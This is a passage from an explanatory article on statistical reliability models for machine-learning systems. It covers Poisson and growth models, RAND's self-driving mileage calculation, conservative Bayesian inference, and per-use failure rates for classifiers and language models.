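# Reliability models for machine-learning systems: what they assume and how they are validated

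## Failures, exposure and the main families of reliability model

A reliability model is a probability model of how often a system fails in use, or of how long it runs before it fails. Engineers fit the model to past failures and use it to predict later ones, for example how many of an airline's engines will need repair next year. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, traces the subject to nineteenth-century marine and life insurers, who needed failure rates to set profitable premiums. Engineers later applied the methods to manufactured parts and, by the 1970s, to software. More recently, statisticians and safety engineers have applied them to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These systems include image classifiers, self-driving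 cars and AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools).

### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a stated function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. The number means little without all three. For example, a lift with a 99.9% chance of getting through a day without a fault has only about a 69% chance of getting through a year, if the days are alike and independent. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021), on which several later papers build, breaks the definition into failure, time and environment. Each of these needs some care in a learned system.

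A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its specification requires, but there is no agreement on which events count as failures for AI. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), an outline for a technical specification, excludes factual correctness, fairness and safety from reliability, which it limits to how long the system runs without failing. Yet in one of its examples, a scheduling agent proposes overlapping meetings, and these proposals count as failures, so the distinction seems hard to maintain. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) uses a much broader definition, which includes unauthorised actions and correct answers that a generative model reached by invalid reasoning. Under this definition, a system succeeds if it detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a human. Two analysts could correctly apply these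 two definitions to the same log of chatbot conversations and report very different failure rates.

For most AI systems, time is better measured as exposure, meaning the amount of use over which the analyst counts failures. Hong and colleagues suggest miles for a self-driving car and the number of calls for an algorithm, and Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls for agents. Without exposure, a failure count can't be turned into a rate. Ten failures in a month is a bad record over a thousand requests but a very good one over ten million.

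The environment of a learned system includes weather and temperature, as for any machine, but its most important part is the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs or conditions in real use.

Accuracy on a benchmark is the share of a fixed set of test items a system gets right. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its guidance on managing AI risk, defines accuracy as closeness to the true value, separately from reliability, and calls for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. NIST's handbook chapter draws the same distinction for factory goods, between a product's quality when it ships and its reliability in daily operation over time.

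Suppose that transcription services A and B both score 99% on a benchmark. Service A errs at random on 1% of requests, whoever sends them. Service B errs on every request from 1% of customers, perhaps those with a particular accent, and never on anyone else's. A randomly chosen customer who sends 100 requests has about a 37% chance of seeing no errors from A and a 99% chance of seeing none from B. The services have the same accuracy but quite different reliability, and working out reliability from accuracy requires knowing how errors are distributed across customers and over time.

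### Single uses and constant rates

The simplest reliability model is the Bernoulli process, in which every use fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k failures in n uses is C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k uses fail, and the chance of none is (1 − p)^n. Service A above is a Bernoulli process with p = 0.01. Service B is not, because anyone who has seen it fail once for a customer can predict the next failure. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, point out that a time scale may mean little for chatbots and other generative systems, and that the error rate per task is then the natural measure. Using that rate mostly amounts to choosing uses as the unit of exposure in the definition of reliability.

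When use is continuous, as in driving, the analyst needs a failure rate. In a Poisson process with constant rate λ, failures occur independently, and the chance of exactly k failures in exposure t is (λt)^k exp(−λt)/k!. The expected number of failures is λt, and the chance of none is exp(−λt). A Poisson process approximates a Bernoulli process when there are many uses and failures are rare.

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has 3 failures in 1 million miles. The estimated rate is 3 per million miles, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8.8. The lower limit is the true rate at which 3 or more failures would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a fleet that fails every 1.6 million miles or one that fails every 114,000 miles.

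Even that wide interval needs several assumptions:

- The company fixed beforehand which events count as failures, and its records include all of them.
- The mileage is correct, and the company chose it in advance. Had it driven until the third failure and stopped there, the exact interval would be 0.6 to 7.2.
- The failures are independent. Three failures at one badly mapped junction are closer to one event than to three.
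- The rate is constant. This matters less for the past than for the future: if the rate fell during the test while failures stayed independent, the interval would still cover the average over the million miles, but it would no longer describe the cars at the end of the test, which are the ones a regulator cares about.
- For any forecast, the miles to come resemble the miles already driven in roads, weather and software version.

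Most of the remaining model families relax one of these.

### Changing rates and unequal units

A non-homogeneous Poisson process still assumes that failure counts in non-overlapping intervals are independent, but it lets the rate λ(t) vary with exposure. The expected number of failures by time t is the mean function m(t), the integral of the rate from 0 to t. The number of failures between s and t follows a Poisson distribution with mean m(t) − m(s). Hong and colleagues give the power law as a common choice: λ(t) = (β/η)(t/η)^(β−1), so that m(t) = (t/η)^β. The rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β = 1 and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, the expected number of failures doubles when exposure quadruples.

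When a unit such as a chip fails once and leaves service, or when an analysis concerns only the first failure in a task, statisticians use the survival curve R(t) and the hazard h(t). R(t) is the probability that the unit is still working at time t. The hazard is the failure rate at time t among units that have lasted until then, h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time. A constant hazard λ gives R(t) = exp(−λt), which is also the probability of no failures by time t in a Poisson process with rate λ. The Weibull distribution, R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), allows the hazard to rise or fall over time. In an example from NIST's handbook, car fuel pumps have β = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours, and a typical driver runs the pump for 800 hours a year, so about 30% of pumps fail within five years. NIST reserves the word "hazard" for units that nobody repairs and uses "rate of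 occurrence of failures" for systems that go back into service. Software that restarts after each crash belongs in the second group, though writers on software often use "hazard" for it.

Differences between units can also look like a trend over time. Frailty is an unobserved factor that makes one vehicle, task or unit more prone to failure than another. Suppose half of the tasks given to an agent have a constant hazard of 1 failure per hour and the other half 0.1. The average hazard among the tasks still running begins at 0.55 per hour and falls to 0.11 after five hours, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed. Each task's hazard stayed constant, but an analyst with only the pooled curve could conclude that the agent becomes more reliable the longer it works. The usual remedy is a model in which each unit or group has its own random effect. Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied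 Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe one for graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer, where the random effects represent the location of the cabinet that housed each processor.

Frailty causes overdispersion in counts, which is more variation than a Poisson model allows. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean μ. If the rate differs between units with relative variance v, the variance of the counts becomes μ + vμ². For vehicles that average 3 failures each, the variance would be 3 if the vehicles were identical and 12 if v = 1. Clustered failures and unrecorded changes in conditions have a similar effect. Analysts commonly check for overdispersion with the Pearson ratio φ, which is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the data, divided by the residual degrees of freedom (the number of observations minus the number of fitted parameters). Under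 a Poisson model, φ should be near 1. If it is clearly larger, the simplest correction, called quasi-Poisson, multiplies the standard errors by √φ.

Pan and colleagues found ratios between 1.1 and 3.0 in four companies' road-test records. After the correction, one company's apparent improvement could not be distinguished from a slope of zero. The correction widens the error bars but doesn't explain the extra variation, so finding out why some vehicles or months are worse still requires a frailty model or better covariates.

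### Software reliability growth models

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is an event that a fault causes. Programmers correct faults as they find them during testing. A software reliability growth model, usually a non-homogeneous Poisson process, has a failure rate that changes as testing and correction proceed.

The best-known is the one that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out its derivation, which rests on the idea that failures appear at a rate proportional to the number of faults left. If a is the expected total number of faults, b the detection rate per fault and m(t) the expected number found by time t, then dm/dt = b(a − m(t)). Starting from m(0) = 0, the solution is

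m(t) = a(1 − exp(−bt)).

The parameter a is the expected number of distinct faults that endless testing would reveal, as *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) explains. The formula also assumes that programmers remove each fault instantly and perfectly, an assumption listed in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013). Most growth models further assume that faults are independent of one another. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) reports that the software researcher Ohba objected to this, holding that faults depend on each other through the logic of the program. Ohba proposed an S-shaped curve, a(1 − (1 + bt)exp(−bt)), in which discoveries start slowly. The same paper remarks that the S shape generally appears when testers measure calendar time instead of execution time. The shape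 may therefore result partly from how time is measured and not only from the software.

Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model has a different mean function:

m(t) = (1/c) log(1 + cdt).

Here d is the failure rate at the start and c controls how fast it decays. Differentiating shows that the rate equals d·exp(−c·m(t)), so each expected failure cuts the rate by the same proportion, and the early corrections reduce it most. In the Goel-Okumoto model, each correction instead lowers the rate by the same amount, b, and the expected number of failures levels off at a, whereas the logarithmic curve keeps rising without limit.

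The choice between the two matters a good deal more than it appears to while testing is under way. Take a Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour, and a Musa-Okumoto curve with d = 1 per hour and c = 0.0136. Both start at one failure per hour. At 50 hours they predict 39 and 38 failures, and at 100 hours both predict 63. Random variation in a count of this size is around eight failures either way, so nobody could tell the curves apart from 100 hours of testing. At 1,000 hours the Goel-Okumoto curve predicts 100 failures in all and a better than 99.9% chance that the next ten hours pass without one. The Musa-Okumoto curve predicts 197 failures and a chance of about 51%. (The chance comes from exp(−(m(t + x) − m(t))), the Poisson probability of no failure in the next x hours.)

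The same problem arises with real data. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a logistic growth curve to 14 days of a published failure history from IBM. The curve steepens throughout those 14 days, but when extended to 21 days it has an inflection, the point where failures begin to slow, at about day 14.6. That is beyond the data used for the fit, so the data do not show that failures would slow. Huynh separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that the formula is mathematically valid, that the fitted curve has a certain shape, and that the underlying process has that shape. Only the third is about the software. In a simulation of 200 histories from a deliberately difficult case, the inference procedure Huynh tested gave a single definite number of inflections for only 22, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

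### What machine learning strains

The 2024 outline for the ISO/IEC specification lists existing reliability models to be included, among them the non-homogeneous Poisson process, two of Musa's models, the Gompertz and Weibull curves, and splines, which are flexible curves joined from short pieces. The work is at an early stage, as ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2026) became a working draft only on 27 May 2026. Whether these models suit learned systems depends on how those systems fail.

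A trained classifier does badly on some kinds of input, and most of its errors can't be traced to a faulty line of code. Its failure rate in use is the average of its failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. If it misreads 1% of daylight images and 20% of night images, it fails on 2.9% of inputs when one image in ten is taken at night and on 8.6% when four in ten are. Hong and colleagues model this by supposing that several types of troublesome event, such as unfamiliar objects, corrupted sensor data and deliberate attacks, arrive at rates λ_j, and that the system turns an event of type j into a failure with probability p_j. The overall failure rate is the sum of λ_j·p_j. Separating the two terms is helpful because a developer can usually work on p_j but has little control over λ_j. Hong and colleagues left modelling the arrivals to later research.

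The mix of inputs also changes after deployment. In the classifier example, the failure rate triples although the software is unchanged, and an analyst who fitted a growth model to the failures alone would conclude that the software was getting worse. This can happen to conventional software too, but Hong and colleagues judge that its operating environment is relatively stable and that AI performance depends much more on the environment. A fitted failure rate therefore stops being valid when either the system or its operational profile changes.

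The Goel-Okumoto model assumes that a programmer makes a repair by finding one fault and removing it. Retraining instead adjusts many of a model's parameters together, and it can remove some errors while creating others. Pan and colleagues propose to treat each retraining or policy change as a repair anyway, record the version, and compare the failure process before and after. That seems workable for detecting a trend, but the Goel-Okumoto parameter a still does not apply, because there is no fixed stock of faults for testing to use up. The operator may not even be the one who makes the repair. In a case from the ISO/IEC outline, a system calls a supplier's language model over the internet, the supplier updates the model, and the output no longer has the format that the system needs. Failures then jump at dates that the operator cannot foresee, and a smooth growth curve cannot reproduce those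 jumps.

In both the Goel-Okumoto and the Musa-Okumoto model, the failure rate falls towards zero as testing continues, so the chance of getting through any fixed period without failure approaches 1. Hong and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, whose algorithms may have intrinsic errors that no amount of testing removes. They point to a model that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds two independent Poisson processes, one with a falling rate and one with a fixed rate. If the falling part is the Goel-Okumoto curve above and the fixed part has a rate of 0.02 per hour, the chance of ten failure-free hours levels off at about 82%. In the first 100 hours, the fixed part adds 2 expected failures to the 63 from the falling part, so it would be hard to detect in early data.

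Independence is also hard to assume in systems with several learned components. The textbook rule, which NIST gives, is to multiply the reliabilities of independent components. By the same logic, two independent detectors that each miss 1% of obstacles would both miss the same one only 0.01% of the time. If they learned from the same data and miss the same obstacles, they both miss 1%, a hundred times as many. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same underlying model tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying without evidence of independence.

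### The SMART framework and four questions for the evidence

Hong and colleagues organise the statistician's share of this work under the acronym SMART:

- Structure: the hardware and software that make up the system, and how they interact with each other and the environment.
- Metrics: what counts as a failure and in what units to measure exposure.
- Analysis of failure causes, which they sort into operating environment, data and model.
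- Reliability assessment: choosing a model, estimating its parameters and predicting.
- Test planning: deciding which data to collect and under what conditions.

The framework is a checklist and contains no claims about how AI systems fail. It is useful in practice because a study that skips the metrics step has nothing sound to assess. Zheng and colleagues also advise matching the model to the form of the recorded data: a Bernoulli model for pass/fail results, a Poisson model for counts, a survival model for times to a first failure, and usually a non-homogeneous Poisson process for repeated failures of one unit. Failure times hold more information than counts or pass/fail results, because they can always be reduced to either but cannot be recovered from them.

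A reliability model can fit the recorded failures and still be wrong, and studies of AI systems differ widely in how thoroughly they check for this. Four questions help in judging these studies.

Failure data can come from a deployed system or from a stand-in, such as a simulator, a laboratory attack or a benchmark. With a stand-in, the experimenter has control and often knows the true cause of each failure. But the experiment's design also sets the operational profile, so the failure rate applies in deployment only if that profile matches that of real use.

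Records of deployed systems often omit exposure. News reports of AI incidents, for instance, can show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often they occur unless the number of uses is also known.

An analyst can fit a constant failure rate to any set of counts. The fit is evidence that the rate is constant only if the analyst also tries a model with a trend or frailty and finds that it does no better, on enough data to reveal a difference. The same holds for studies of AI agents that relate success to task length, where a constant hazard is one of several candidate models.

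A good fit is weak evidence for a reliability model, so it matters whether the model's predictions were checked on unseen data. The two growth curves that agreed for 100 hours are an example. In principle, it is easy to test which one predicts better by fitting both to the early failures, recording what each predicts for the later ones, and comparing those predictions with what happens.

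## Mathematical arguments: how much failure-free operation a claim needs

Analysts can compare reliability models only when they have failure data to fit them to. For the most serious outcomes, such as fatal crashes, developers hope to record no failures, so the question is how much a failure-free record can prove.

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a car's failure rate is below a bound p. If the true rate were p or higher, the Poisson chance of n failure-free miles would be at most exp(−pn). Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

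n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

A failure-free record of this length supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below p. The 95% means that a car with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a car that passed has a rate below p, because that also depends on how plausible such a rate was before the test.

### The RAND calculation

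Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile and n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. More common events need much less driving. To show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles), the same fleet would need 3.9 million failure-free miles. For reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles), it would need 1.6 million, which it could drive in about a month.

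The 275 million miles are a lower limit, because real fleets will have fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers when its true fatality rate is 20% lower. It would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Driving 11 billion miles would take the same fleet about 500 years. The required mileage rises roughly with the inverse square of the difference in fatality rates, so a 5% improvement would need 215 billion miles.

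These figures also assume that the human death rate is fixed and known, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, partly because cars improved. The 2013 figure includes motorcyclists, who die at about twenty times the overall rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before release. Waymo, the largest US developer, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, and driverless fleets have driven many more since.

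In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, concluded that testing alone would take infeasibly long to show that software has an extremely low failure rate. For example, if a controller must fail less than once in a billion hours, the formula gives 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

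A failure-free record is also weak evidence that a system will run without failure for as long again or longer. If an assessor starts with all failure rates equally plausible, n failure-free miles leave only about a 50% chance that the next n miles will be failure-free. After 275 million miles without a death, for example, the chance of another 275 million without one would be about 50%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

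Bayesian inference can combine a car's road-test record with other evidence, such as simulations, design checks and experience with similar systems. The assessor describes this other evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior based on the test record. The calculation requires a complete prior, but nobody has evidence for every detail of its shape. When the record contains no failures or only one, the answer can depend heavily on details that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience, though the shape would hardly matter with thousands of failures.

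Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the statements about the prior that the assessor can defend, and reporting the least favourable posterior consistent with them. Researchers first developed it for conventional safety software, such as nuclear protection systems, and for records with no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to records with a few failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) is a longer version of that paper.

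Their assessor has confidence θ that the probability of a fatality per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor is also certain that this probability is not below some floor, which they set at 10^−15, because a tyre or an engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. Infinitely many priors satisfy both conditions. The theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that the probability is below p, which has only two possible values.

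The reason is clearest from the viewpoint of a sceptic who must respect the two statements but wants posterior confidence in the claim to be as low as possible. That confidence is G/(G + B), where G is the total prior probability on rates up to p, with each rate weighted by how probable the record is at that rate, and B is the same quantity for rates above p. The sceptic therefore wants a small G and a large B.

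1. The assessor has left a probability of 1 − θ somewhere above the goal. Any of it that lies between ε and p would help the claim, so the sceptic moves all of it above p.
2. Among the rates above p, the sceptic picks the one that fits the record best. When there are no failures, this is the lowest, a rate just above p.
3. Among the rates up to ε, the sceptic picks the one that fits the record worst. When there are no failures, this is the highest, ε itself.

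Spreading the probability over more rates could only raise G or lower B, so two points are enough. For a failure-free record the result is simple to write as odds:

odds that the rate is below p = [θ/(1 − θ)] × exp(n(p − ε)).

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues take the human fatality rate as the bound, p = 1.09 × 10^−8, and set a goal 100 times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10^−10. If the assessor is 90% confident before the road test that the cars meet the goal, the odds start at 9 to 1 and need to grow only 2.1-fold. Each million failure-free miles multiplies the odds by about 1.011, so 69 million miles are enough. If the prior confidence is 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and need to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

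A method called "conservative" can require a quarter of RAND's mileage because the two calculations start from different information and 95% means something different in each. By the formula above, a prior confidence of about 49% requires the same 275 million miles as RAND's calculation. A prior confidence of 95% requires no miles, because the assessor is already confident enough before any driving.

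The saving therefore depends on how well the prior is justified. Being 90% sure of one death per 9 billion miles is itself a claim of ultra-high reliability, and checking it by RAND's method would take 27 billion failure-free miles. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), using a prior could make testing feasible for a developer who already has relatively high confidence in the car. That is correct, but most of the difficulty now lies in justifying that confidence.

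### Why the goal limits the claim

No amount of failure-free driving lets this assessor claim a rate below ε. The two statements are consistent with a prior in which every acceptable car has a rate of exactly ε. That prior gives any lower rate a probability of zero, and Bayesian updating leaves it at zero.

Claims just above the goal are possible but require very many failure-free miles, because n grows without limit as p approaches ε. With a prior confidence of 0.9, a claim of 1.2 × 10^−10 needs about 68 billion failure-free miles, compared with 25 billion under RAND's formula. The conservative method requires more miles than RAND's formula for any claim less than about a third above the goal. Zhao and colleagues regard this limit as a strength, since the conclusion cannot be stronger than the prior beliefs allow. An assessor with evidence for a stronger prior belief, such as some confidence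 that the rate is well below ε, could add it and make a stronger claim.

A less demanding reliability claim requires fewer failure-free miles. For example, the goal for a farm vehicle in a fenced area might be one failure per 10,000 miles, and the claim one per 1,000. With a prior confidence of 0.9 that the vehicle meets the goal, the claim requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under RAND's formula.

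### When failures occur

A failure changes the worst-case prior. At a failure rate x, the probability of a record with k failures in n miles is proportional to x^k (1 − x)^(n−k), which peaks at x = k/n. Rates far below k/n now fit the record badly, so the sceptic can move the probability θ from the goal down to the floor and argue that a car that met its goal would almost never have produced these deaths.

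Zhao and colleagues calculated the miles needed for 95% confidence in two cases, using the 0.9 prior and two commonly used complete priors.

| Prior | Rate below 8.72 × 10^−9 after 43 deaths | Rate below 4.12 × 10^−9 after 1 death |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.40 billion miles | 1.15 billion miles |
| Jeffreys (weighted towards very low and very high rates) | 6.33 billion | 0.95 billion |
| Conservative, θ = 0.9 | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

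The "classical" row in their table gives 4.97 billion and 243 million miles, which are the distances RAND's formula requires to show that a fleet beats the human rate of 1.09 × 10^−8 when its true rates are 8.72 × 10^−9 and 4.12 × 10^−9. The other rows give the miles needed to show that the rate is below those smaller numbers, so they are not directly comparable with the classical row. For the same claims as the other rows, a classical calculation gives nearly the same mileage as the uniform prior. Compared with that calculation, conservative inference needs about 12 times as many miles after 43 deaths and about three times as many after one.

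Most of that difference comes from the floor. When the sceptic uses the floor f, the formula becomes approximately

n = [ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) + k ln(p/f)]/p.

With 43 deaths, the term containing the prior confidence θ contributes 0.7 to the bracket and the term containing the floor contributes 687. Cutting θ from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise the mileage by less than 1%, while raising the floor from 10^−15 to 10^−12 would lower it from 79 to 45 billion miles. An assessor probably has little basis for choosing between those two floors, so the 79 billion miles is better treated as a sign of how little the two prior statements rule out than as a target for road testing.

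Suppose a company has driven the 69 million failure-free miles and claimed to match human drivers, and then one of its cars kills someone. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 1.5 billion further miles without a death to restore 95% confidence in that claim. If it had instead used a uniform prior and started from RAND's 275 million miles, it would need about 160 million more.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study the worst-case probability that software will handle its next m uses correctly. If the assessor states only how likely the failure probability is to lie below some value, with no floor above zero, then a single failure permanently reduces this worst-case probability to zero, however many successes are also observed. This is because the assessor's statement allows for the possibility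 that good software never fails, in which case software that has failed must be bad. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

They also measured how many more failure-free uses are needed when the prior is only partly specified. For a 99% chance of 46 further correct uses, a fully specified uniform prior requires 4,602 failure-free uses. An assessor who specifies only how much probability that prior gives to each of three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, needs 46,861. After one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The partly specified prior requires roughly ten times as many uses when there are no failures, and the gap remains large as failures accumulate.

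A critic might object that no assessor holds such a prior, and that the worst case even changes with the data, placing the acceptable car at the goal before the first death and at the floor after it. Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the prior need only be one an assessor could have held without contradicting the stated evidence, since the resulting doubts would then have been justified. This seems a fair defence of the result as a lower limit, but it means the figure should not be used as an estimate.

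The worst-case prior also depends on which quantity the assessor wants to calculate. Zhao and colleagues found that confidence in a bound and the expected failure rate have different worst-case priors. An assessor who uses the prior for one to calculate the other will get an answer that is too optimistic while believing it to be cautious.

### The constant rate and its defence

All of these calculations treat each mile as a Bernoulli trial with the same failure probability. Zhao and colleagues concede that this may not hold but defend it as an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. It also allows a direct comparison with RAND, which made the same assumption.

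Their main engineering argument concerns cars that carry a simple safety subsystem with no machine learning, such as one that stops the car. If that subsystem prevents most accidents, the car's accident rate could stay roughly constant while the learned driving software changes. They note two weaknesses in this argument. Retraining alters the kinds of error the subsystem has to catch, so its success rate can change too. An earlier statistical study also found that accident rates appeared constant over time, but they do not consider that enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

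The same subsystem is also their main reason for thinking that a prior confidence as high as 0.9 could be realistic, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A car that relies on learned software throughout would lose this support for both the constant rate and the prior.

Independence matters at least as much. Suppose software fails on one use in 1,000 on average, but its failures come in unbroken runs of about 1,000, as when it keeps failing on a rare road layout until someone intervenes. If failures were independent, a test of 3,000 uses would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. With the runs, that chance is more than 99%, so passing the test would give almost no support for the 95% confidence from the formula.

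*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) builds doubt about whether tests are independent into the assessment method. In its example of a nuclear plant's protection system, assuming independence could make the conclusions extremely optimistic. The companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), adds a case where a failure-free record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. The effect of assuming independence ranged from slight to too large to ignore.

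Salako and Muhammad (2026) replace independent uses with a Markov chain, in which the chance of failure depends on the outcome of the previous use, and let the assessor state a degree of confidence in independence. As failure-free uses accumulate, worst-case confidence in the system's reliability first rises, then falls, eventually to zero, unless the assessor is certain of independence. A very long failure-free run is some evidence of reliability, but software with long quiet spells between failures would also produce one, and the worst-case analysis gives more weight to that explanation once the run is long enough. Evidence about how failures cluster could resolve this, but more test miles of the same kind cannot.

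### New roads and new versions

If the roads in service are twice as dangerous for the car as the test roads, 275 million failure-free test miles support an upper bound of 2.18 × 10^−8 per mile on the service roads, twice the human rate. Strictly, each software update also needs its own 275 million failure-free miles. A growth curve fitted to earlier versions cannot show that the latest one meets the bound, because the update may have made the car less safe.

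An extension in Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper uses two rates, one for the old version or city (A) and one for the new (B). The assessor adds a third statement, that B is no more dangerous than A with probability φ. The worst-case prior has three points. With probability θ + φ − 1, both rates equal the goal. With probability 1 − θ, both are at the bound. With probability 1 − φ, A's rate is at the floor and B's rate is at the bound.

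Suppose A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and θ is 0.9. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's record counts fully for B, and B needs no further miles. If φ is 0.99, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and if φ is 0.8, it needs about 170 million.

The last number is higher than the 69 million miles A needed with no earlier driving because the prior confidence in A was 90%, while the statements guarantee only 70% confidence that B meets the goal. An assessor who started with 70% confidence in B and ignored A would need about 194 million miles, so A's record reduces the requirement by roughly 20 million. Too much driving in A can even weaken the case for B, because a long clean record makes it more plausible that A is nearly perfect, which favours the possibility that A is excellent and B is not.

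Salako and Muhammad (2026) summarise later extensions of the idea. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2022) extended the arguments from safe operation before a change to safety after it, under assumptions of improvement. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) proposed releasing cars in stages. They calculate a conservative estimate of the chance of failure-free operation over a limited period ahead, and let the fleet expand as the failure-free record grows. This limits how many people are exposed while the evidence is weak, which may be more achievable than demonstrating a fatality rate before release.

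### Records that leave out detail

A count of failures can be too coarse if it doesn't distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and many logs would record only that it failed. The missing label makes no difference until the first failure, after which it matters a great deal.

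In the example, the monitor makes about 9 × 10^11 correct decisions and then one error. If the analysis ignores the type of error, about 10^10 further correct decisions restore 95% confidence. If it includes the type, and the assessor has set a minimum probability for each kind of error, about 10^13 are needed. If the assessor has set a minimum only for the two kinds together, no number of further correct decisions is enough. A good monitor might then never make this kind of error, so a single one is very strong evidence that the monitor is not good.

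An assessor who ignored the labels could thus follow the conservative method correctly and still reach an optimistic answer. Popov (2026) made a similar criticism of assessments that treat a car as a black box and ignore its operating modes. Salako and Muhammad accept the point, and answer that the guarantee covers only the evidence and model used in the calculation. They propose that, when the labels are missing, an assessor calculate the worst case for every way of dividing the failures between the types and keep the lowest result.

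### What only data can settle

The two-point theorem is a mathematical result, so crash records cannot refute it. If the miles are Bernoulli trials and the prior statements are true of the assessor's beliefs, confidence cannot be lower than the formula gives. Whether a particular fleet satisfies those conditions is an empirical question, and a failure-free record is unusually poor evidence for answering it, because a log with no deaths is compatible with a constant rate, a rising one, or deaths that come in clusters. Analysts have to look at more frequent events, such as minor crashes, and assume that fatal crashes follow the same pattern.

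An organisation could also test the prior by following the systems to which its assessors gave 90% confidence and counting how many met their goals in service. For a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, roughly 30,000 failure-free miles per system would be informative. For a goal of one death per 9 billion miles, the follow-up would need more driving than the road test that the prior was meant to shorten. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called the justification of such strong priors an unsolved problem, and all the later extensions still need that justification.

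## Sampled test inputs: estimating the chance of failure per use

Most classifiers and language models fail often enough for a tester to count the failures. The tester needs inputs that resemble real use and someone to judge which outputs were wrong, but not the hundreds of millions of failure-free uses required to support a claim about fatal crashes.

The usual model treats each use as a random draw from the operational profile. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is either right or wrong about each possible input, and its failure probability per use is the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write it as

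λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where Op(x) is the probability density of input x in real use, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. If successive inputs are independent draws from a fixed profile, failures follow a Bernoulli process with probability λ, although nothing inside the classifier is random.

A language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so I(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1. In one test, though, nearly all the uncertainty was about which problem came up. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1% of 257 programming problems on the first attempt and 49.4% in at least one of three attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 47.1% chance of success, the second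 figure would be about 85%.

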